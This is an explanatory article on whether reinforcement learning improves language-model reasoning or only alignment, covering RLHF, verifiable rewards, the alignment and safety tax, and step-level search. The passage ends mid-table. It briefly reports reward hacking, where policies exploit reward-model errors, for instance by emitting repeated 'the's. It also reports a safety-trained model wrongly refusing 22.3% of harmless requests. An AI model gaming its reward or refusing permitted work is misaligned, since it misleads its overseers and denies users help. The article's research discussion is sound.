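# Reinforcement learning and reasoning in large language models: does it improve reasoning or only alignment?

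## How language models are trained and where reinforcement learning enters

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it late in training, after the model has learned from a large amount of text. They first adopted it widely to make models follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Since late 2024 they have also used it to train models on mathematics and programming problems, with a program checking each answer. Some researchers think RL can give a model reasoning abilities it lacked, while others think it changes only how the model behaves or how reliably it shows abilities it already had.

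### Pretraining, imitation and chains of thought

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and it writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining is the stage that first gives these probabilities their shape. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens of existing text and, at every position, adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the objective in essence as

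maximise the average of log π(next token, given all earlier tokens)

where π stands for the model's probabilities. Each token carries the same weight, whether it belongs to a proof or to an advertisement.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its training data. Given an exam question, it may well write another exam question instead of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by imitation. It keeps the pretraining objective but trains the model to predict good answers to prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe led to ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and assembled some 13,000 training prompts.

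Training a model on example answers from another model, usually a stronger one, is called distillation. It takes little compute and often works well. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, points out that, as in other forms of imitation, the student model trains on its teacher's text rather than its own. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would not make, it has no examples of how to continue from there, and its errors compound.

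Some of the text that models imitate shows problems worked out step by step. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes how prompting alone can produce one. Given a few worked examples, or just the words "Let's think step by step", a model writes intermediate steps and does substantially better on complex tasks. Writing the steps helps partly because the model computes each new token from the text so far, so it can use a result it has written down in the next step.

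In this dispute, reasoning means solving problems that need several dependent steps. For example, when adding up the prime numbers below 20, a solver who forgets the 19 gets 58 instead of 77, even if the addition is correct. The article *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* defines reasoning more loosely, as producing intermediate steps before a final answer. That definition works for describing what models print, but it also counts steps that don't help solve the problem.

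### Learning from a score

RL starts from answers that the model itself writes. In RL terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far and the action as the next token. The reward stays at zero until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one can also treat a complete answer as a single action.

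Training repeats a short cycle of sampling an answer, scoring it and shifting the parameters to make that answer more or less probable. The policy gradient is the rule for the shift. Its classic form, REINFORCE, dates from 1992:

change in parameters = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(answer, given prompt)

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. The baseline is typically the model's average reward, so an answer counts as good only when its reward is above that average.

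Suppose a model gives only two answers to the prime-number question, 77 with probability 0.2 and 58 with probability 0.8. It has one parameter per answer, each answer's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its parameter, and the step size is 0.5. The rule then raises the sampled answer's parameter by 0.5 × (reward − baseline) × (1 − that answer's probability) and lowers the other parameter by the same amount. If the model samples 77 and earns a reward of 1, with no baseline, the parameter for 77 rises by 0.4 and the parameter for 58 falls by 0.4. This multiplies the odds of 77 by *e*⁰·⁸, or about 2.2.

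| Sampled answer | Reward | Baseline | Chance of 77 before | Chance of 77 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 1 | none | 20% | 35.7% |
| 58 | 0 | none | 20% | 20% |
| 77 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 32.2% |
| 58 | 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 20.6% |

With the baseline, a wrong answer also changes the model, because it scores below average. The average update is the same with or without the baseline, and it moves the gap between the two numbers by 0.16. The baseline only makes updates vary less from one sample to the next. PPO and GRPO, the algorithms in common use, build on this rule and limit how much a single update can change the model.

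Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula. Training on the answer 77 would produce the first row of the table every time, because each example has a weight of 1. Wang and colleagues also show that if a model repeatedly samples its own answers, discards the wrong ones and imitates the rest, the update has the form of a policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0. Ordinary fine-tuning supplies the answer, whereas RL has to wait until the model produces 77 itself. That takes five attempts on average if the probability of 77 is 0.2, and a million if it is one in a million. If every answer in a batch is wrong, the average reward is zero and the model isn't updated. Fine-tuning on a written solution would raise the probability at once. Much of the dispute over whether RL creates new abilities therefore depends on how often the base model already reaches a correct solution by chance.

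### The two objectives

The policy gradient works with any score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's rankings. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, split the rankings into pairs, and trained the reward model to score each answer so that the scores predict which answer in a pair a person prefers. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The reward model then replaces the contractors and scores as many answers as training requires.

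Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the name. With x for the prompt, y for an answer that the model samples, and E for the average over both, the objectives in their usual modern form are:

| | RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to maximise | E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) | E[ c(x, y) ] |
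| Score | r(x, y): a number that predicts human preference | c(x, y): 1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0 |
| What it needs | A large set of human comparisons | Problems with a checkable answer |

The term KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. It is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the model's own answers. In the two-answer problem, it is 0.07 when the chance of 77 has risen from 20% to 35.7%, and 1.54 when the chance has reached 99%. The constant β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

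If this training ran perfectly, the final policy would give each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(x, y)/β). With a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for 58, the chance of 77 would be about 40% for β = 1, 65% for β = 0.5 and above 99.9% for β = 0.1. An answer with a probability of exactly zero under the reference model would stay at zero whatever its reward. Real models almost never assign an exact zero, so the formula does not prove that RL is limited to abilities the model already had, but it does show why a strong penalty keeps a model close to where it started.

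The KL penalty is associated with RLHF more by convention than by necessity, and training with a checker otherwise uses the same algorithms. *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF objective and changed only the source of the reward. Lambert reports in *Lecture 5* that most later training on single-turn mathematics sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero because a checker is hard to exploit, and that developers have begun to restore the penalty for agents that work on long tasks.

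### What each reward registers

A reward model scores the whole answer, so clarity, tone and completeness can all affect the score. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, which has many good answers and no definitive one. But the reward model predicts what a particular group of people would prefer and can't check whether an answer is true, so it can score a polished wrong answer above a clumsy correct one. People's preferences also differ, and InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. The model being trained can also learn to give kinds of answer that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. To limit this, *DeepSeek-R1* uses preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final RL stage.

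A checker scores the same answer the same way every time and takes very little compute. It can also accept answers that nobody wrote down in advance. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on test inputs and rewards any program that passes. But it checks only the result, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out earns a 1, and a sound derivation with a slip in the last line earns a 0. The reward doesn't depend on readability either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL alone with rewards for correct answers and a fixed layout, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language in the successor model, performance fell slightly.

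Developers tend to use programmatic checks when a task allows them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual reason for choosing RLVR, which is that a program could check the answer to every training prompt unambiguously, so no noisy reward model was needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible but concedes that this is mostly hard to do for open-ended helpfulness. Some methods fall between RLHF and RLVR. For example, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies rewards from a judge model that awards points for each criterion on a list and adds them up. Lambert calls the clean division between RLHF and RLVR a teaching device that is rare in practice, because developers now mix the rewards.

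### One score for a whole answer

Imitation gives the model a target at every token, whereas RL with outcome rewards gives it one number after the answer is finished. In the standard setup, which *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes, every token in the answer receives that same number, so an update strengthens even a false start within a successful answer. Thinking Machines gives the example of a model that answers 21 to an arithmetic question and learns only that the answer is wrong. The model can't tell from this whether its mistake was in the order of operations or the arithmetic. Thinking Machines compares this to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is the result of the game.

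Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* roughly estimates the difference. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information. (It carries 0.72 bits in the two-answer problem, and almost none once a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.) A training run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each therefore yields at most 320,000 bits, and the whole training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 5.3 million answers, yields at most about 5.3 million. Pretraining extracts information from each of tens of trillions of tokens. To test whether a small number of added parameters can hold what a model learns from RL, the company froze a model of 8 billion parameters and trained only a small add-on, which at its smallest had about 3 million. On mathematics problems, RL on the add-on did as well as RL on the entire model.

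Such counts limit how much the reward can specify, but a habit such as checking each line takes few bits to specify and changes every answer the model gives. The counts therefore don't show that RL can only bring out behaviour already present in the base model, as some people have concluded from them. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts that argument with RL's evident success. The counts do make it implausible that right-or-wrong verdicts alone could teach a model a large body of new facts.

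### What RL is used for and what it does

"Does RL help?" can be a question about the training's purpose or about its effect on the model's abilities, and the two may differ. Developers use RLHF for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people want. For Ouyang and colleagues, that meant acting on the user's intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. Developers use RLVR mostly to improve reasoning.

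In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same optimiser and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. The base model solved 71.6% of MATH500, a set of competition problems. Training on mathematics prompts with a checker raised this to 79.8%. Training on chat prompts with a preference reward model, which had no correct answers to compare against, raised it to 79.2%. On HumanEval, a programming test, the base model scored 58.5%, the checker run 82.9% and the preference run 82.3%. The two runs differed clearly only in open conversation, measured by the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, where the win rate was 4.3% for the base model, 29.9% for the checker run and 61.2% for the preference run.

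Better formatting does not explain the mathematics gains. Only 1.8% of the base model's MATH500 answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training. Training for alignment can evidently raise scores on reasoning tests. It is harder to say whether it does so only by changing behaviour, since Yin and colleagues suspect that a strong preference model already encodes something about correctness. The choice of base model also matters, because it can be difficult to separate what a model learned during RL from what it had learned before. Thinking Machines ran their main mathematics comparison on a Llama model because Qwen's pretraining data is known to include material that improves its mathematics.

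## The argument that reinforcement learning serves alignment and not reasoning

Until late 2024, many people who followed language models held that RL made them more obliging and did nothing for their reasoning. Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. RL in language models means RLHF.
2. RLHF rewards answers that people like, which need not be correct.
3. A model's abilities come from pretraining.
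4. RLHF leaves reasoning unchanged or makes it worse.

The conclusion follows if RLHF is the only RL in use and does not improve reasoning. The claims about the reward and about pretraining give reasons to expect that RLHF does not improve reasoning, so they matter most where measurements are missing or disagree. The measurements disagree partly because several compare models that differ in more than their RL training.

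### What a preference reward can teach

Andrej Karpathy's post *RLHF is just barely RL* (August 2024) makes a well-known case against preference rewards. Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, compared RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players. AlphaGo played games of Go and learned from whether it won. To train it by RLHF, developers would instead ask people which of two board positions they liked better. The developers would train a reward model on perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, then train the program to reach positions that the reward model scores highly.

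Karpathy expected a Go program trained with RLHF to fail, in part because a position can look good to people and still lose. He thought it was a much worse problem that the reward model is a large network trained on a limited sample of positions, so RL would soon find unfamiliar positions that it scores highly by accident. Similarly, after too much RLHF, a language model may answer many prompts with a string of repeated "the"s because the reward model accidentally scores that string highly. Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data, but the policy then finds others. They therefore stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas AlphaGo could keep improving as long as it kept playing.

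Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had earlier measured how soon this happens. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy with one reward model and used the other as an independent check. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the policy's scores from both models rose together. Beyond that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent progress came from errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. The limit Karpathy described is real, but a good deal of useful training can happen before the policy reaches it.

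Rewarding a model for answers people like can also make it more correct, provided that people prefer correct answers often enough. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell facts from attractive falsehoods. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF then improved its score by a large amount, though OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data overlapped with the test. Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF improved TruthfulQA scores in their large models, and that the effect grew with model size. The premise that preference is a proxy for correctness is right, but it does not follow that training on preference leaves correctness unchanged.

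Karpathy himself thought RLHF worthwhile. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several, so comparisons can teach a model things its human trainers could not write themselves. He also disagreed with the argument's conclusion. He called RL powerful and thought a language model trained on real rewards might beat humans at open-ended problem solving. He complained that nobody had convincingly done this at scale, because jokes and article summaries are hard to score objectively.

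### GPT-4's exams before and after RLHF

The usual evidence for the claims about pretraining and about unchanged reasoning was GPT-4. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams to the base model and to the model after RLHF. The models averaged 73.7% and 74.0% respectively, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining. Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. The table shows the scores for all the mathematics, physics and chemistry exams in the set.

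| Exam (multiple choice) | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AMC 10 | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| AP Statistics | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| AP Physics 2 | 62.2% | 71.1% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| USNCO chemistry, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| AMC 12 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |

The fall in calculus best supports the argument, but it is a drop of only four correct answers, from 30 to 26 out of 45. Even if only those four answers changed between the two models, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The score on AMC 12, a competition for school students, rose by three questions out of 25. The average over all nine exams rose from 55.1% to 59.6%, so the results give no sign that RLHF damaged quantitative reasoning in particular.

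OpenAI began each exam prompt with worked questions that included explanations and answers, and the model then wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. These examples gave the base model the format it would otherwise have lacked. OpenAI left the essay and free-response questions out of the comparison because the RLHF model's ability to follow instructions would have given it an unfair advantage. The exams therefore compare what the two models can do when a prompt has shown them how to behave, and on that measure RLHF changed little.

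This supports the premise that RLHF leaves reasoning unchanged, at least for one large model. It is weaker evidence about where abilities can come from. OpenAI's RLHF rewarded answers that people preferred and proper refusals of harmful requests, and there is no reason to expect such rewards to teach calculus. The result does not show whether training aimed at an ability such as calculus would improve it.

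RLHF did make GPT-4 less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are correct. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI found the base model highly calibrated and the RLHF model much less so. Calibration concerns confidence, so a model can lose it without solving fewer problems. The formula for the ideal RLHF policy may explain the loss. It multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), so the resulting probabilities reflect how much people like an answer as well as how likely it is to be right.

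### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the ability a model loses when it is trained to behave as people want. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. A year later, the InstructGPT team found that RLHF lowered their model's scores on some standard language tests. As Bai and colleagues note, the team then mixed pretraining into the RL, so that the model kept training on ordinary text prediction while it learned from the reward. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues also measured declines in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering after RLHF, and found that merging models worked best of the remedies they tried. Such tasks mostly need few steps that build on one another,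 so the declines are weak evidence about reasoning.

In *GPT-Fathom*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did include mathematics when they ran OpenAI's older models through more than 20 tests, using the same settings throughout. Three of these were successive models from the GPT-3.5 series: a base model, that model fine-tuned on good answers, and the fine-tuned model after RLHF. The tests included GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (school competition problems) and BBH (23 varied reasoning tasks).

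| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.2% | 47.3% | 59.4% |
| MATH | 10.2% | 8.5% | 15.6% |
| BBH | 71.6% | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| MMLU | 69.1% | 62.1% | 63.7% |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 24.2% | 29.3% | 57.6% |
| HumanEval, 100 attempts | 91.5% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the RLHF model was about as good as the base model or slightly worse on most tests, with programming as the exception. This became a standard piece of evidence for the alignment tax. But most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, as the middle column shows. On GSM8K the score fell by 12.9 points with fine-tuning and then rose by 12.1 with RLHF, and the RLHF step also raised every other score in the table. It did lower the scores on LAMBADA and HellaSwag, which test how well a model completes a passage of text. Comparing only the first and last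 columns would wrongly attribute the fine-tuning loss to RL. Zheng and colleagues caution that OpenAI generally used the best data it had at the time for each model, so the steps may differ in their data as well as their method.

The argument's best remaining support is in the two HumanEval rows. The RLHF model solved more than twice as many programming problems as the base model with one attempt at each, but slightly fewer with 100 attempts. Zheng and colleagues took the score at 100 attempts as a measure of what a model can solve at all, and inferred that fine-tuning and RLHF help the model find on its first attempt solutions it could already find occasionally. On this reading, RLHF makes a model much more useful without extending its abilities.

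Bai and colleagues isolated RL better, because they did no supervised fine-tuning on written answers. They applied RLHF to models of many sizes and tested each before and after on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The small models scored worse afterward, a loss the team called a severe alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved in zero-shot tests, in which the prompt contains only the question, and did as well as before in few-shot tests, in which solved examples come first. These larger models beat their base versions on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had already trained on code. Bai and colleagues gave an "almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models, and they warned against drawing conclusions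 from small ones. They suspect that larger models lose less because they generally forget less when training moves on to something new.

Solved examples show a base model what the questioner wants, and RLHF added nothing when the prompt included them. The gain therefore probably came from the large models learning to do without examples what they could already do with them. This explanation fits the results for GPT-4, whose exam prompts also contained examples. The gain counts against the claim that RLHF makes large models worse, but it does not support the idea that RLHF taught them to reason.

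### Preference training that raises mathematics scores

Unlike these comparisons, the experiment by Yin and colleagues described in the previous section varied only the reward, and its results are the hardest to reconcile with the argument. Besides the two runs reported there, they used the preference model on mathematics prompts and both kinds of reward on questions collected from the web about many subjects. The base model scored 71.6% on MATH500 and 4.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

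| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Preference model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Chat | Preference model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

The choice of reward and prompts made little difference to mathematics scores. Chat training raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points, although only 4.4% of its 5,000 prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Two runs of one configuration with different random seeds differed by 2.0 points on MATH500, so random variation could explain the small gaps in the table, but the rise from chat training is well outside that range. Answer checking still did better on AIME, a harder competition, scoring 14.3% against 11.7% for chat training and 7.7% for the base model.

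By contrast, when Yin and colleagues trained the base model by imitation on the same scale, using 5,000 chat conversations, its MATH500 score fell from 71.6% to 46.2%. This agrees with the pattern in the OpenAI models, where the losses came with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF recovered much of them. Yin and colleagues also found that alignment training could improve a model that had already had reasoning training. A model first trained with RL on checked mathematics answers rose from 79.8% to 83.2% on MATH500 after further RL on chat prompts with the preference model.

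In the error analysis described earlier, the researchers attributed most of the improvement to better reasoning, but some of the drop in reasoning errors may come from the model learning to finish its answers. A second language model sorted the wrong answers, and the researchers inspected the format errors by hand. They counted answers that collapsed into repetition or only restated the problem as reasoning errors, and a base model gives such answers more often than a trained one. In a separate test of open-ended questions, a quarter of the base model's answers ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with 1.4% after chat training.

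The speed of the improvement also suggests that much of the ability was already there. After 15 rounds of training with only 1,000 chat prompts, the model had made well over half of its total gain on MATH500, reaching 76.4%, while its conversation score was still far from its eventual level. So few prompts, almost none of them mathematical, seem unlikely to have taught the model new mathematics. Tests with many attempts are inconclusive. When each model had 32 attempts at 90 AIME problems, the chat-trained model solved three more than the base model, but on the 2026 exam alone it solved three fewer.

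Yin and colleagues suspect that the preference model already encodes something about correctness. If so, the preference reward is partly a reward for correctness. When they replaced the reward model with a smaller one built on Llama-3.2-3B, chat training still raised the MATH500 score to 78.6%. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B solves only 43.6% of those problems, so the reward model was probably not passing on superior mathematical knowledge. It could still have scored careful work higher because, as Karpathy argued in defence of RLHF, judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

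The result held for a Qwen model twice the size, which chat training raised from 68.4% to 81.0%. It was much weaker for the one model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which rose from 43.6% to 47.2% with chat training and to 46.8% with checked mathematics. Earlier instruction training may have left that model with less unused ability for RL to bring out, though Qwen's unusual pretraining could also explain the difference. All the models were small, answered in a single turn and did not use the long chains of thought of current reasoning models. Within those limits, the experiment refutes the claim that RLHF cannot raise reasoning scores. It leaves open the weaker claim that RLHF raises them by making existing ability more reliable.

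### Safety training and reasoning models

The alignment tax takes a new form in reasoning models. Developers often train a model to reason and then to refuse harmful requests, and the second stage can undo part of the first. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on s1.1-32B, an open model that had learned to reason by imitating worked solutions. That training had raised its average score on three mathematics and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that the model gave harmful answers to, from 16.7% to 60.4%.

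Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 safety examples. In one version, each example gave a short, fixed thought and then a refusal. This cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the reasoning average fell to 32.5%, lower than before the model had any reasoning training. In the other version, a long chain of thought preceded each refusal. The reasoning average fell only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers were still harmful. They called this trade-off a safety tax and thought it might be unavoidable when reasoning training and safety training are done one after the other.

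Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning throughout, although people sometimes cite this result as evidence that RL for alignment damages reasoning. In their data, the damage also seems to depend more on the kind of training text than on the safety goal. A second model, which DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only about one point on the science test GPQA after training on the long safety examples, compared with seven points for s1.1-32B. Those examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and the team guessed that text resembling a model's own output disturbs it less. The second model's safety also improved less, with harmful answers falling only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

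Later work supports the guess. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared three sources of safety training across five model configurations: examples from another model, examples the model wrote itself, and token-by-token guidance as the model wrote. On average, both safety and reasoning improved at each step from the first source to the last. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which introduced the method based on self-written examples, found that on a very small Qwen model the method preserved reasoning about as well as RL did and took much less time. Changing less of the network also helps. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained only a small add-on for safety and kept reasoning close to its original level, with safety comparable to full training. A rank-one add-on, the simplest possible,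 was enough for the best trade-off.

RL avoids the problem of foreign text, since the model trains on its own answers, but it does not remove the tax. *EOPSA* (2026) suggests that the coarse reward is the cause, since a single safety score also affects tokens that have nothing to do with safety. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the tax in *SAVeR²*, defining it as the drop in a model's average reasoning score during safety training, or zero if there is no drop. They applied several methods to three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged the results on two mathematics tests, two programming tests and MMLU. In their comparison, PPO and GRPO use a single reward for safe answers, and STAR-1 is based on supervised fine-tuning.

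| Model size | Before safety training | STAR-1 | PPO | GRPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 43.5% | 44.1% | 44.2% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 61.5% | 62.1% | 61.8% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 68.7% | 72.2% | 72.5% | 73.8% |

Ordinary RL for safety thus cost between about one and four points, and supervised fine-tuning cost more at every size. The team's own method, SAVeR², trains on safety and reasoning problems together and compares the two directions in which they would move the model's parameters. Let g_s be the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for reasoning. If they point in conflicting directions, so that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

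corrected g_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

For example, if g_s is (1, −1) and g_r is (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (1, 0). The correction keeps the part of the update that improves safety and removes the part that would undo the model's reasoning. This protects reasoning only to a first approximation, because a gradient describes the effect of very small steps. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on MATH500 with the correction and 90.6% without it.

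The best current methods therefore bring the tax on these models close to zero, partly by continuing to reward correct answers to reasoning problems. The outcome thus reflects some reasoning training as well as safety training. However, the SAVeR² model wrongly refused an average of 22.3% of requests across three sets of harmless requests, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. The team also applied its method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. MMLU depends heavily on knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about long chains of reasoning. The experiments also start from open models released in early 2025, and the effects on the leading models of late 2026 may be quite different.

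### When RL stopped meaning RLHF

The premise that RL means RLHF fairly described commercial chatbots when Karpathy called RLHF the third and last major stage of training, after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. It already left out some research, since DeepSeek had applied RL to mathematics problems in its DeepSeekMath model earlier in 2024. It stopped being true of leading products in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 made such a method public in January 2025. Later teaching material, such as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, lists preference tuning and RLVR as separate parts of training.

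Without that premise, no result about RLHF can establish that RL in general adds nothing to reasoning. GPT-4's flat exam average shows how one combination of preference and safety rewards affected one model. The safety tax comes from training for something other than reasoning. Neither result shows what happens when the reward depends on solving the problem, which was the kind of RL Karpathy wanted to see.

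Karpathy's criticism of preference rewards still applies wherever no program can check the answer. A preference model can still be exploited, even if it helps at first, and many everyday requests have no clear outcome like winning a game. Karpathy has since come to doubt RL with objective rewards as well. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he had become pessimistic about RL for training language models and saw the main challenge as building a large and varied set of environments where models can try out decisions.

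The premise about pretraining has held up best because it never depended on the kind of reward. Someone can accept that RLVR raises scores on mathematics tests and still hold that it only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do after pretraining. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, for instance, argues that reasoning models still get most of their capabilities from imitating human text. Defenders of this view now need to show only that the base model could have solved the same problems with enough attempts, not that RL leaves scores unchanged.

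## Searching over reasoning paths with reinforcement learning

AlphaGo combined learning with search. Before each move, it looked ahead through many possible continuations and compared where they led. Several research groups have tried to do the same for reasoning. A program explores different next steps in an argument, drops the unpromising ones and trains the model on paths that end in a correct answer. The argument that RL only improves alignment does not account for this use. How well the method works depends mostly on whether there is a way to judge a step before the answer is finished.

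### Reasoning steps as moves

The proposal treats each problem as a game for one player.

| | Go | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| State | The position on the board | The problem plus the steps written so far |
| Action | A legal move | The next step, such as a line of algebra |
| Reward | Win or loss at the end | 1 for a correct final answer, otherwise 0 |
| Value of a state | The chance of winning from there | The chance of reaching a correct answer from there |

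If x is the problem and z₁, z₂, … are the steps, the state after t steps is s = (x, z₁, …, z_t). An action adds one step to the state. The value V(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s in its usual way, ends with a correct answer. It equals the average value of the possible next states, weighted by how likely the model is to move to each:

V(s) = Σ π(z | s) × V(s followed by z)

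In the prime-number problem, a state might be the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17. Suppose the model appends 19 with probability 0.9 and then always gets the sum right. Otherwise, it ends the list and wrongly answers 58. The value of the state is then 0.9. Appending 19 raises the value to 1, and ending the list lowers it to 0.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, consider a program that is given these exact values and chooses each step with probability proportional to π(z | s) × V(s followed by z). Its answers would all be correct, and they would appear in the same proportions as among the model's own correct answers. This search finds only answers the model could in principle write already, but it can find rare ones in far fewer attempts. If a problem needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, sampling whole answers takes about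 a million attempts per success, while choosing step by step takes about 40 proposed steps.

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, used search to train its network. The network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a tree search used both to find better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then made the network more likely to suggest those moves, which improved the next search.

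Language differs from Go in ways that make this loop hard to copy. A Go position offers at most 361 moves, but a ten-token step from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possibilities, so a search can consider only the few that the model proposes. AlphaZero could also begin with random play, because every game produced a winner. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that a language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, so RL on reasoning has to start from a pretrained model. Reasoning also needs many separate problems, whereas AlphaZero generated all its games from one starting position.

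The most serious difference from Go is that the value of a partial argument is harder to estimate. A value network for Go can learn from millions of finished games on the same board, but an argument about prime numbers has little in common with one about chemical bonds. A half-finished argument may also look sound and still not lead to a solution.

### What a step checker is worth

Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole solution right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a perfect checker examines each step and allows the model up to three independent tries, a step fails only when all three are wrong, which happens one time in 8,000. The chance of getting all 20 steps right then rises to about 99.75%.

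An imperfect checker can accept a wrong step or reject a correct one. The table shows the effect of each error when the model has three tries per step and gives up on the problem if the checker rejects all three.

| Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Chance that one step is right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | No checker | 95% | 35.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 99.99% | 99.75% |
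| 20% | 0% | 98.95% | 81.0% |
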